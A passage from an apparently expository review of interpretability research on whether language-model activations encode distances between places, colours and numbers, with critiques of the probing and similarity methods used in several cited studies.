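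*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) examined this coordinate system in the 7-billion-parameter model, using 17,381 places in the mainland United States. An ordinary probe looks for a quantity the researcher has chosen, such as latitude. Modell's method instead searches all smooth functions of location for those a linear probe can predict best. The best one was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. Three functions stood out from the rest, and plotting them gave a bent sheet, which agrees with the curved maps Karkada and colleagues describe.

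Modell then rotated the 32 best functions so that each would be close to zero over most of the country. Many of them picked out a single state. The rotation favours localised patterns, but it uses no information about state borders. The model therefore seems to represent both gradual position and something like state membership. If so, two neighbouring towns on opposite sides of a state line could be farther apart in the activations than two towns at opposite ends of one state, even though a probe would place all four correctly.

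Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested distance directly in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* They invented a 100 km by 100 km region with 1,024 places and trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences stating the distance and compass bearing from one place to another, holding back a fifth of the pairs. The model's distances for the held-back pairs were wrong by 0.11% on average. Straight-line distances between the model's activations for the places also correlated strongly with distances on the map. However, the training text stated distances between places outright, which ordinary text rarely does.

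One of their results seems to contradict this. A linear probe recovered each place's coordinates with an R² of at least 0.97. But when they put the activations of two places side by side and trained a linear probe to predict the distance between the places, its R² was only 0.20, compared with 1.00 for a nonlinear probe.

The problem lies in the probe. A linear probe on two activations can only add a score for the first place to a score for the second. The distance between two places is

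√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²),

which isn't a sum of this kind, because the same place is close to some places and far from others. The best a sum can do is give higher scores to places near the edge of the map, which are farther from everything else on average. For places spread evenly over a square, this explains about 23% of the variation in distance. The probe's 0.20 is therefore close to the most it could have reached even if the network contained a perfect map. The correlation test avoids this problem, because it calculates the distances between activations before comparing them with the map.

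Xia and colleagues also trained a second version of the model, scoring it only on its answers about distance and bearing and not on the place names in the questions. Its answers were even more accurate, with an average error of 0.003% for distance. Yet even a nonlinear probe located places with an average error of 23 km, compared with 1.2 km in the first version. They concluded that a model doesn't need an orderly layout of places to predict distances.

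That may be too strong, because they probed only the last layer. In a transformer, the last layer's output at a name is used only to predict the next token. This version was not trained to predict that token, so nothing in its training made that output useful. The map could still be in earlier layers, which later positions in the question draw on.

### One world, seven geometries

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, varied the tasks that networks performed on a fixed world of 5,075 real cities. Each city appeared only as a code such as "c_1234", so its spelling carried no information about its location. The seven tasks included giving the distance between two cities, giving an angle, and deciding whether two line segments between cities cross.

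Networks trained on different tasks arranged the same cities very differently. The angle task produced a two-dimensional surface, the compass task produced separate clusters, and the distance task produced thin threads. The distance network's geometry was particularly unlike the others'. A network can therefore learn to output distances between cities without arranging the cities like a map. A linear probe could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of the networks.

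Training each network on two or three tasks raised the average similarity (CKA) between networks to about 0.85 in several layers, even when the networks had no task in common. In a network trained on all seven tasks, a plot of the main directions of variation showed a recognisable world map without any probe. These results support the argument behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. They may also explain why language models, which have to answer many kinds of questions about places, develop something like a map. But CKA compares the networks with each other, not with the globe, and a recognisable map can still have distorted distances.

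Even the network with the world map did not use it as a single shared store of locations. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and taught the network about them through one task at a time. Learning the cities through the angle task also made the network considerably better at using them in the other tasks, but after learning them through the distance task, it could use them only for distances.

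### Whether longitude forms a loop

Maps of the whole world raise a further problem, because longitude wraps around. Fiji and Samoa are a little over 1,100 km apart, but Fiji is at about 178° east and Samoa at about 172° west, so a probe for longitude in degrees has to put them at opposite ends of the map. A perfect score on Gurnee and Tegmark's test would therefore indicate a flat map with a cut down the Pacific. A model that represented the Earth as a globe would score lower for it.

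A fairer target would be a place's position on a globe of radius 1. For latitude φ and longitude λ, this is

(cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ).

Straight-line distances between such points rank pairs of places in the same order as distances over the surface.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tested the loop without a trained probe, using a Google text-embedding model. They took example places from the two ends of a range, subtracted one group's embeddings from the other's to get a direction, and ranked all other places along it. On a set of famous places, the rankings correlated at 0.94 with longitude and 0.80 with latitude.

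To look for a loop, they divided the world's larger cities into three eastward arcs, from Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. They measured how well the orders matched with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.79 for the first arc, 0.45 for the second and 0.85 for the third. They concluded only that the model may represent longitude as a circle.

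The Pacific result counts against a flat strip. If the cities lay on a straight line from west to east, Los Angeles would be farther from Tokyo than Manhattan is, and the American cities on this arc would be in reverse order. But the correct order could also arise without a closed loop. If each city's embedding simply resembled those of nearby cities, and nothing connected Hawaii to the western Pacific, resemblance to Manhattan would still order the American cities, and resemblance to Tokyo would order those on Tokyo's side.

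The texts also included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so the country names alone could separate the two sides. Feuerstein and colleagues did not calculate a baseline from spelling. A stronger test would compare pairs such as Fiji and Samoa with pairs of islands equally far apart elsewhere.

The models' answers don't settle whether they hold maps of the world. *GPSBench* (2026), which tests how language models handle GPS coordinates, reports that models asked to name the city at a given location tend to get the country and province right but choose a larger city nearby. This is consistent with a coarse map. On another task, the few failures came on long routes across the 180° meridian. But in the example the paper analyses, the intermediate steps were correct and the model failed to finish the calculation, so the failure is little evidence of how the model represents longitude.

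### Why simple features dominate distances

Even when a model has a good map, the distance between the activations for two places may mostly reflect something other than the places' locations. An activation for a place also encodes what kind of place it is, how its name is written and much more, and all of this contributes to the distance. Ideally, the features the model uses most would also contribute most.

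Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that this often isn't so in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks to give two answers about lists of 32 yes-or-no inputs. The easy answer copied one input, and the hard answer was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned both perfectly, including for new inputs. But a follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy answer accounted for more than half of the variance of the activations and the hard one for only about 5%.

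When two independent features are each on half the time, each feature's share of the variance is proportional to the square of the distance between its "on" and "off" positions. Changing the easy feature therefore moves the activation about √(50/5), or 3.2, times as far as changing the hard one. As a result, an input can be closer to one that needs the opposite answer to the hard question than to one that needs the same answer.

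The network still uses the hard feature, despite its small share of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues moved activations along the direction for either feature, that feature's answer flipped and the other stayed the same, unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the hard feature's answer took a smaller change. The imbalance arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. There are also more ways to compute a hard feature, which spreads its variance over more directions. Features that appeared in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones that appeared in half.

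The bias isn't universal. In one experiment with a ResNet, a type of image network, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although shape was harder to learn. In some of the simple networks, combining a training technique called dropout with a common optimiser slightly reversed the bias. An auditor therefore can't correct for the bias with a fixed rule.

The bias also affects representational similarity analysis, which compares tables of distances. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Networks trained only on the hard task didn't look very similar to each other either. *Representation biases* adds the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the visible patterns reveal almost nothing about the calculation.

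Something similar probably happens with places. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the first several directions of greatest variation in Llama-2's representations separated types of place rather than locations. The representations of two lakes on different continents may well be closer together than those of a lake and the town on its shore. Even if raw distances match kilometres poorly, directions that carry less variance could still hold an accurate map.

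Researchers can use a probe to find those directions, but measuring distances in the probe's output brings back the earlier problem, since a probe can stretch or shrink each direction until the map looks right. Modell's method offers a way to avoid this. After finding functions f₁, f₂, … of location that a probe can predict, it estimates the direction u_k along which the activations actually move as each function changes. The part of the distance between places z and z′ that comes from location is then the length of

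u₁(f₁(z) − f₁(z′)) + u₂(f₂(z) − f₂(z′)) + …,

measured on the model's own scale. Modell used this to study the shape of the map and did not compare the lengths with kilometres. Adding the corresponding vectors for dates changed Llama-2's answers about when songs, films and books came out, but Modell did not try the same with places.

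## Whether text alone teaches the distances between colours

Writers often state how far apart two cities are, but hardly ever how far apart two colours are. The known distances between colours come from experiments in which people judged how different coloured samples looked. A model trained only on text is not given these samples, so if its activations still arrange colours as people see them, it must have learned the arrangement from what people write.

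### A yardstick made from human vision

The usual reference is CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976. It gives every colour three coordinates: L\* for lightness, a\* for its position between green and red, and b\* for its position between blue and yellow. The aim was that equal distances should look like equal differences. In the original version, the distance between two colours is

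ΔE = √((ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)²),

and people can just notice a difference of about 2.3 under controlled conditions.

CIELAB works better for small colour differences than for large ones. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* (2026) cites evidence that a colour halfway between two others doesn't always look equally similar to both. According to *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* (2026), colour science still has no generally accepted measure of perceived difference.

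In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita and colleagues (2023) compared CIELAB with similarity ratings that 426 people with typical colour vision gave for pairs of 93 colours. The rank correlation was 0.71, so even a model that reproduced human judgements perfectly would not match CIELAB perfectly.

Two OpenAI models also rated the same pairs, with each colour given as a hex code, the six-character code that web pages use. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with people's, and GPT-3.5's had 0.62. In a harder test, an algorithm had to match the colours in two tables of distances without labels. Chance would give about 1% correct matches. The algorithm correctly matched 91.4% of the colours between people and GPT-4, 11.8% between people and GPT-3.5, and 4.3% between people and CIELAB.

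GPT-4 could therefore predict human judgements better than the standard formula does. But this result comes from the models' answers, which a model could work out from the colour codes without storing colours at the right distances. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) also relied on answers, recovering the colour wheel from GPT models' ratings. GPT-4 may also have learned from images, so the weaker result for GPT-3.5 is better evidence of what text alone teaches.

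### Eighteen colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked at activations instead. In a survey they used, 51 people named each of 330 Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples. They gave each colour term a position by averaging the CIELAB coordinates of all chips with that name. They then put each of the 18 most common terms into 366 simple sentences about the colour of an object, and averaged the term's activations over those sentences in each of three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

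In BERT's best layer, the distances between colour terms matched CIELAB with a Kendall's τ of 0.24. BERT and CIELAB therefore rank two random pairs of colours in the same order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In both, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, but the order of distances within such clusters did not match consistently. Smaller versions of BERT matched CIELAB less well, with a τ of 0.08 for the smallest.

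Simple word statistics recovered part of the same structure. Co-occurrence counts scored 0.11 to 0.17, and fastText, a word embedding model, scored 0.23. BERT's lead over fastText was tiny, although Abdou and colleagues concluded that BERT captures the structure markedly better. BERT also had an advantage because its score came from the best of many layers. Its average over layers was only 0.19.

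Their second test gave much higher scores. A linear probe predicted the CIELAB coordinates of chips left out of its training data, and explained about 75 percentage points more of the variance than a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. But each chip's representation was an average of the activations for the terms people used for it, weighted by how many people used each term. Neighbouring chips get similar mixtures of names, so they would have similar representations even if the model assigned every term a random vector. This probably explains why co-occurrence counts scored almost as well, at 70 to 72 points.

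How people use a colour word also affected its position. Words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well, much as the verb "may" shifts the position of the month "May". Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues suggest that people communicate warm colours more precisely because important objects tend to have them.

### Thousands of descriptions, layer by layer

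Loyola and colleagues extended the test to modern models and free descriptions. They used five text-only models and PaliGemma2, which also takes images. One dataset contains 8,521 mostly plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green". Another has 21,364 more inventive names in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night". The third has 122 Munsell chips. They averaged the activations over each description's tokens, then compared the similarities between descriptions with the similarities between their colours in CIELAB, using a version of CKA that gives more weight to close pairs.

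The table shows their results for plain English descriptions in the text-only models. Layer 0 holds the token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers a model looks up before any attention. A basic colour term is one of eleven common words, such as "red" or "brown".

| Model | Highest score (layer) | Last layer | Highest, with a basic term | Highest, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 (1) | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
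| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 (1) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 (0) | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.22 (0) | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 (0) | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The match with perception is weak everywhere and falls by 56% to 88% between its peak and the last layer. Loyola and colleagues place the peak in the early to middle layers, and across their datasets it ranges from layer 0 to layer 6. For the descriptions in the table, it comes at the very start. In three of the five models, averaging the token embeddings gives the best match, before the model has combined "dark" with "green". That fits the view that the structure comes from word statistics.

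Loyola and colleagues suggest that later layers lose the match because they prepare to predict the next token, which rarely depends on fine differences in colour. They also found that the match was weaker in layers where a few directions accounted for most of the variation. Such a layer could still encode colour, but colour would contribute little to the distances.

Descriptions with a basic colour term scored three to four times as high as the rest, which included "dull teal" and "shark skin". For Gemma-2-2B, this comparison used only 27 descriptions of each kind. Loyola and colleagues take the gap as a sign that common colour words evoke perceptual structure, but shared tokens could explain it more simply. "Dark green" and "light green" share a token, so averaging over tokens makes them similar whatever the model has learned about green. A model in which all eleven basic words were equally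 far apart would still score above zero, because CIELAB also places greens near other greens. Like the imaginary model with one unrelated direction per country, this model would represent the groups but not the distances between them.

The Munsell chips' apparent advantage over the descriptions in matching CIELAB came mostly from sample size. When Loyola and colleagues reduced the English descriptions to random sets of 122, the highest scores rose to between 0.20 and 0.26 and the last-layer scores to between 0.08 and 0.17. The match for the chips still persisted better into the later layers. The paper doesn't say how it put the chips into words, so the wording could explain this difference.

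Languages matched each other much more closely than they matched CIELAB. On matched sets of colours, the average score between two languages was 0.56 to 0.71 in layer 0, depending on the model, and 0.29 to 0.56 in the last layer. Some of this gap may again come from smaller samples, since eight of the ten languages had fewer than 450 descriptions. But the small English samples always scored well below 0.56 against CIELAB, so sample size can't explain the whole gap. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared across languages, and acknowledge that shared word fragments probably contribute to it.

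The representations of colours in different languages agree with each other but do not agree well with CIELAB, which is awkward for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

The paper's own figures don't support its further claim that linear probes sort colours best in exactly the layers that match CIELAB best. Mistral's probe was most accurate at layer 6, Llama's at layer 4 and Qwen's at layer 2, but all three models matched CIELAB best at layer 0 when given plain English descriptions. Loyola and colleagues calculated 120 correlations between geometry and probe accuracy, and 12.5% were statistically significant, when about 5% would be by chance.

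### How a hue circle can appear anyway

These low scores seem to conflict with the circle of hues that Modell and colleagues found in an OpenAI text-embedding model. The colours in their plot ran in the usual order, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. Word statistics could produce such a circle if co-occurrence depends only on separation around the colour wheel, as Karkada and colleagues assume for cyclic domains.

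Much of the difference comes from the choice of colours. Modell and colleagues started with names from a large online survey, then removed greyish colours, very bright ones, and names that did not obviously refer to a colour, such as fruits and gemstones. They also removed some outliers. They put every remaining name into the same sentence and kept only the three main directions of variation. After these steps, hue was the main remaining difference. Loyola and colleagues kept colours of every lightness and saturation, and their descriptions differed in much more than colour.

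A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model contains a perfect copy of CIELAB's three coordinates, equally strong, which accounts for 10% of the variance in its activations. The other 90% is unrelated to colour and spread evenly over ten more directions. If the colours themselves vary equally along all three coordinates, linear CKA is

1 / √(1 + (3/10) · (0.9/0.1)²) ≈ 0.20.

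A score of 0.2 could therefore come from a poor colour map or from a perfect one inside a much larger space. (Loyola and colleagues used a nonlinear version of the measure, which would give a somewhat different figure.) To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to isolate the part of the activations that varies with colour and measure distances there.

The scores also depend on how a description is turned into a single list of numbers. When Loyola and colleagues used only the last token instead of the average over tokens, the highest score rose slightly in Llama and Qwen, to 0.24 and 0.23, but fell to 0.03 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.04 in Mistral. Comparing models by the last token would therefore suggest large differences in colour knowledge that almost disappear with averaging.

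The studies also use different standards. Colours form a circle in the right order if each has the right neighbours, whereas Kendall's τ and CKA also depend on pairs of colours that are far apart.

### Whether seeing images closes the gap

Goodfire gives colour as an example of how networks mirror the world, with smooth surfaces representing hue, saturation and lightness, but this claim is about image models. In a preliminary test, Abdou and colleagues found that two early models trained on both images and text did no better than text-only ones.

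Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested three recent models of this kind on shapes in 100 hues, evenly spaced around the HSV colour wheel, a simple arrangement of the colours that a screen can produce. The centroids formed a closed loop in all three models, but the greens were bunched together. The loop doesn't preserve the order of distances, because similarity fell as the hues got farther apart, up to about 90 degrees, and then rose again for some more distant hues, like the ripples in Claude's character count.

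Savietto and colleagues attribute the bunching of the greens to the category "green" in language. But equal angles on the HSV wheel aren't equal perceived differences. For fully saturated screen colours, moving 30 degrees from green towards yellow covers a distance of about 19 in CIELAB, while moving 30 degrees from red to orange covers about 40, so a model that matched human vision would also bunch the greens to some extent. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* (2024) reports that human judgements also have category effects, which grow with the size of the colour difference.

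The distances between activations in these models do predict some of their behaviour. Savietto and colleagues asked the models which of several coloured squares was most similar to a target. The models' confidence had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.84 with the similarity between activations, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on the HSV wheel. The two measures were about equally good at predicting which square the models chose. The study did not test distance in CIELAB, which would have been a stronger competitor than HSV.

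Models that take images also name typical colours most reliably. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), five models agreed with people on the names of 94% to 98% of highly saturated, typical Munsell chips. On the full set of 330 chips, they agreed with a computational model of colour naming 70% to 83% of the time.

Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared eleven image networks with human colour categories more directly. They used 86 categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. The categories overlap, so a colour can be partly red and partly dark red. They showed the networks the 330 Munsell chips as shaded spheres and correlated the distances between the networks' activations with the distances between the colours' category memberships. They then calculated how much of the agreement remained after controlling for CIELAB distance.

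Two masked autoencoders, networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of images, did best, with correlations of about 0.67 before the control and about 0.46 after it. No other network exceeded 0.58 before the control or 0.28 after it. The five networks trained to match images with text scored between 0.44 and 0.56 before the control, and one of them showed no agreement after it. Their match with human categories was high at the input and declined through the layers, while the autoencoders kept theirs to the end. This may be because a network that has to rebuild pixels can't discard colour. The networks also differ in training data and other respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

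These correlations can't be compared directly with the language models' CKA scores. Images also contain colour in their pixels, and even raw pixel values would place similar colours close together. Igali and Shamoi did not report a score for raw pixels, so it is unclear how much of the agreement the networks learned. The decline through the layers suggests that many of the networks receive a good colour space and then lose part of it. In photographs, linear probes on the text-matched networks identified the main object's colour 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than the background's. For the autoencoders, the two accuracies were almost equal.

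## Which distance between numbers a model encodes

Numbers have several exact measures of distance that give different results, whereas colour science has no settled measure. The simplest distance between two numbers is their difference. Logarithmic distance depends on their ratio, so 2 is as far from 4 as 200 is from 400. Digit-edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, counts the digits that must be changed, added or removed to turn one written number into the other. Distance on a last-digit circle depends only on the final digits, which are arranged in a ring with 9 next to 0.

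| Pair | Difference | Logarithmic | Digit edits | Last-digit circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 1 | 0.005 | 3 | one step apart |
| 200 and 201 | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | one step apart |
| 200 and 300 | 100 | 0.41 | 1 | same point |

The number 300 is much farther from 200 than 199 is when distance is measured by difference or ratio. It is closer than 199 when distance is measured by digit edits, and it coincides with 200 when numbers are placed on a circle by their last digit. Researchers have found evidence for each of these distances in language models, sometimes in the same model.

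### Compression towards larger numbers

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested whether models space numbers logarithmically, as people are thought to do. They gave six models prompts that repeat each number after an equals sign, using numbers up to 20 and numbers within about 20 of 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. They then projected the activations at the last equals sign onto their main direction of variation. β is the ratio of each gap between successive powers of ten to the one before it. Positions are proportional to the numbers if β = 10 and logarithmic if β = 1.

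In all six models, β was between 0.54 and 1.33, far closer to logarithmic spacing than to proportional spacing. Five models also had the numbers almost in order, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, but in Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was 0.41.

Near a power of ten, however, a number's logarithm is almost the same thing as its length in digits. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used strings of random letters with similar lengths in tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, the letter strings had a rank correlation of 0.89 and a β of 0.53, compared with 0.94 and 0.54 for the numbers, so a direction that encodes length could explain both results. In LLaMA-2-7B, the letter strings were much less orderly than the numbers, which makes length a weaker explanation there.

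The result also depends on how the direction is chosen. In Mistral 7B, β went from 1.05 to 14.9, with a margin of error of 8.3, when the direction was fitted to track the numbers' values as closely as possible. The two figures come from different layers, but they suggest that fitting the direction to the values can hide the compression.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes on LLaMA-2 and Mistral models that were reading addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. The probes predicted log₂(x) instead of x because the numbers covered such a wide range, and their predictions correlated strongly with the true values. "Linearly" in the title describes the probe, which recovers a logarithmic quantity, so the result does not contradict the logarithmic account, although the title appears to.

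The probes could also have achieved a high correlation from the length of the numbers alone. Each length from 2 to 10 digits was equally common, and if numbers of the same length are evenly distributed, length explains about 99% of the variation in log₂(x). In the earliest layers, the probes did mostly sort numbers by length. On a stricter measure, the probes came within 1% of the true number (an error of 2 for a number near 200) less than half the time in every layer.

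Zhu and colleagues also pushed Mistral's activations along the probe's direction while it answered 4-digit sums. At best, this raised the answer 73% of the time. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the experiment shows that the direction affects magnitude but doesn't test how numbers are spaced along it.

### Straight up close, curved overall

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, proposed the same way to reconcile the two accounts as AlQuabeh and colleagues had. A logarithmic curve is almost straight over a short range, so a linear probe can recover numbers from it even though the overall spacing is compressed.

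The mathematics supports this. Between 190 and 210, the logarithm stays within about 1% of its total rise from a straight line. Between 1 and 1,000 it is strongly curved, with half of the logarithmic distance lying below 32. Even over that range, predicting each whole number from its logarithm with a straight line explains about 76% of the variation. A linear probe for the number itself could therefore score fairly well on a purely logarithmic representation. But there was less to reconcile than Cacioli assumed, because the probes in the supposedly conflicting study already predicted logarithms.

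Cacioli's own evidence for compression is stronger, because it uses distances between activations without a trained probe. The study put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five simple sentences and compared the distances between their activation centroids with both logarithmic distances and plain differences. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic distances and 0.51 to 0.69 for plain differences. Logarithmic distance also fitted better in every layer in the second half of both main models. The number of digits explained some of the variation, but much less than the logarithm did.

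Cacioli moved activations along a direction for logarithmic magnitude and measured how much the model's choice of the larger quantity shifted. At layer 5, the shift was about four times as large as with random directions. It was only 1.2 times as large at layer 23, even though the match with logarithmic distance was strongest there. The probe that supplied the direction had 4,096 weights but was fitted to only 26 numbers, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. Later layers might also use magnitude in a way that this intervention can't affect.

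The frequency of numbers in text may explain the compression. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of a whole number n falls roughly as n^(−0.77). If a model gave each part of the number line space in proportion to how often it appears in text, positions would grow as n^0.23, and each tenfold step would be about 1.7 times as long as the one before. The exponent fitted to the models was about 0.01, which makes the steps almost equal, so this simple rule predicts some compression, but less than the models have. Cacioli considers the frequencies close enough to the ideal case, and notes that nobody has tested the explanation by training models on numbers with different frequencies.

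### A circle for each digit

The mistakes models make in arithmetic suggest a different geometry. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers. Most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong. They also asked it which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit. The model was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If it had compared positions on a number line, a difference in the hundreds should have been the easiest to detect.

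Levy and Geva then trained a probe for each digit to map the activation to a point on a circle with ten positions. On numbers left out of training, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Llama's tokenizer encodes each number up to 999 as a single token, so the digits don't simply come from separate input tokens. For most other bases, accuracy was below 20%. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also reports that digits form clearer clusters and a circular layout in deeper layers.

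A probe designed to place whole numbers around one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. The model could still represent magnitude, because with 2,000 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 0.18 degrees apart, and even a good approximate representation of size would fail the test.

Representing each digit on its own circle gives another set of distances. If all three circles have radius 1, moving one digit by one step covers a straight-line distance of 2 sin(π/10), or 0.62. So 200 is 0.62 from both 201 and 300. All three digits change by one step between 199 and 200, so these numbers are √3 times as far apart, or 1.07. Unlike the number of digit edits, this distance also depends on how far each digit moves. Changing 200 to 700 moves the first digit to the opposite side of its circle, a distance of 2.

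To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle while Llama added zero to a number. Moving the tens digit of 375 this way, for example, should produce 325. Llama gave the exact expected result in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a result close to it in about half. A random guess would be exactly right 0.1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may have other representations of the same number.

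### A helix through the numbers

In the formula that *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives for the number helix, the activation for a number a is a weighted combination of a itself, which gives the straight line, and of

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

If the line and circles lie in perpendicular directions, the squared distance between a and b is

s²(a − b)² + Σ 4r_T² sin²(π(a − b)/T),

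where s is the length of one step along the line, r_T is the radius of the circle with period T, and the sum runs over the four periods. If the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 are large enough, 20 is closer to 30 than to 25.

On a helix, the distance between two numbers depends only on their difference, so 19 and 20 are as far apart as 20 and 21. If each digit has its own circle, 19 and 20 are farther apart than 20 and 21, because both digits change from 19 to 20. Comparing many pairs like these would help to distinguish the two accounts, which otherwise predict similar last-digit patterns.

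The helix was fitted to numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the main direction of variation has a sharp break at 100, where numbers gain a third digit, so the same curve can't simply be extended to 199 and 200.

### Periodic patterns that say little about distance

Periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear in many models, as they do in Llama's base-10 addition for months. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treated the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 as a signal and measured its strength at each frequency. The transformers, other kinds of language model and classical word embeddings they tested all had spikes at these three periods. Counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

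A spike doesn't establish that numbers with the same last digit are close together. Fu and colleagues prove this with an example. Write each number as a last digit r and a remaining part m, so that 237 has r = 7 and m = 23, and place it on a line at

Ar + Bm.

The averages for the ten last digits are always spaced A apart, so changing B doesn't affect the spike. When B is small, the numbers form ten separate groups, but when B is large, numbers with different last digits mix together and a linear probe does little better than guessing. As with the weekday centroids, the averages can be well separated even when the individual points overlap.

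Real networks can also have a spike at period 10 even when a linear probe can't recover the last digit. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the larger spike, but a linear probe for its last digit performed at chance. On the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect).

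Experiments that changed the training text show that the transformer learns usable information about a number's last digit both from the words around the number and from other numbers nearby. When the researchers replaced every number with one drawn at random according to overall frequency, the spikes remained but the transformer's probe score fell to chance. The score fell to 29 when they kept sequences of numbers intact but moved them into unrelated text, and it was 45 when each training sequence contained at most one number.

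Learning arithmetic can also produce these patterns. Networks trained to add in base 10 developed clear groups for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while networks trained in base 15 developed them for 3, 5 and 15. Networks trained in base 16 developed no clear groups of this kind. A number's last digit depends on the base, so these distances reflect how numbers are written rather than how large they are.

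### Why one curve is not enough

Local straightness can't explain the periodic patterns, because a nearly straight curve keeps going in one direction from 200 to 210, while a circle that encodes the last digit makes a complete turn.

Cacioli argued that logarithmic spacing captures the dominant structure, but never ran the planned check for leftover periodic patterns, because it was to take place only if the logarithmic, linear and power-law models all fitted poorly. The choice of numbers would also have made it hard to see a circle that arranges numbers by their last digit. Of the 17 numbers above 9, 16 end in 0 (the exception is the number 15) and would share one point on the circle.

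A better explanation is that one activation contains several representations in different directions. If these directions are perpendicular, their squared distances add up. Suppose an activation contains a line for the natural logarithm of the number and a last-digit circle of radius 1. Between 1 and 1,000, the line contributes 6.9 and the circle can contribute at most 2, so distances between widely spaced numbers appear logarithmic. Between 200 and 209, the line contributes at most 0.04, so the circle determines almost all of the distance. In this imaginary model, 200 is closer to 300 (0.41) than to 201 (0.62).

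Studies that sample different numbers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same activations. The relative sizes in this example are invented, and in a real model they could vary by layer.

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found that models' similarity judgements reflect both logarithmic distance and digit-edit distance. They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. For numbers above zero, their logarithmic distance is almost exactly one minus the smaller number divided by the larger, which gives 0.33 for 200 and 300. On average, logarithmic distance explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, digit-edit distance explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%.

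The mixture changed with the prompt. Writing the numbers as *int(200)*, which marks them as whole numbers in programming, reduced the share explained by digit edits alone to 16%. Writing them as *str(200)*, which marks them as text, raised that share to 31% and lowered the logarithmic share to 41%. In Llama 3.1 70B, switching to base 4 made digit edits slightly more important than logarithmic distance.

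Marjieh and colleagues also trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating. The probe for logarithmic distance had a correlation of 0.92 with its target, and the probe for digit edits had a correlation of 0.65. These results show that both distances are available to the model at that point. They don't measure how far apart the numbers' own activations are, because the probes predict the result of comparing two numbers.

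The mixture can cause mistakes. A model that relied on digit edits would choose a test tube at 685 parts per million over one at 791 as closer to a required 785. On three-digit questions of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B made this error 37% of the time and GPT-4o 0.02% of the time. With five digits, the error rates were 47% and 0.4%.

### Whether the task changes the geometry

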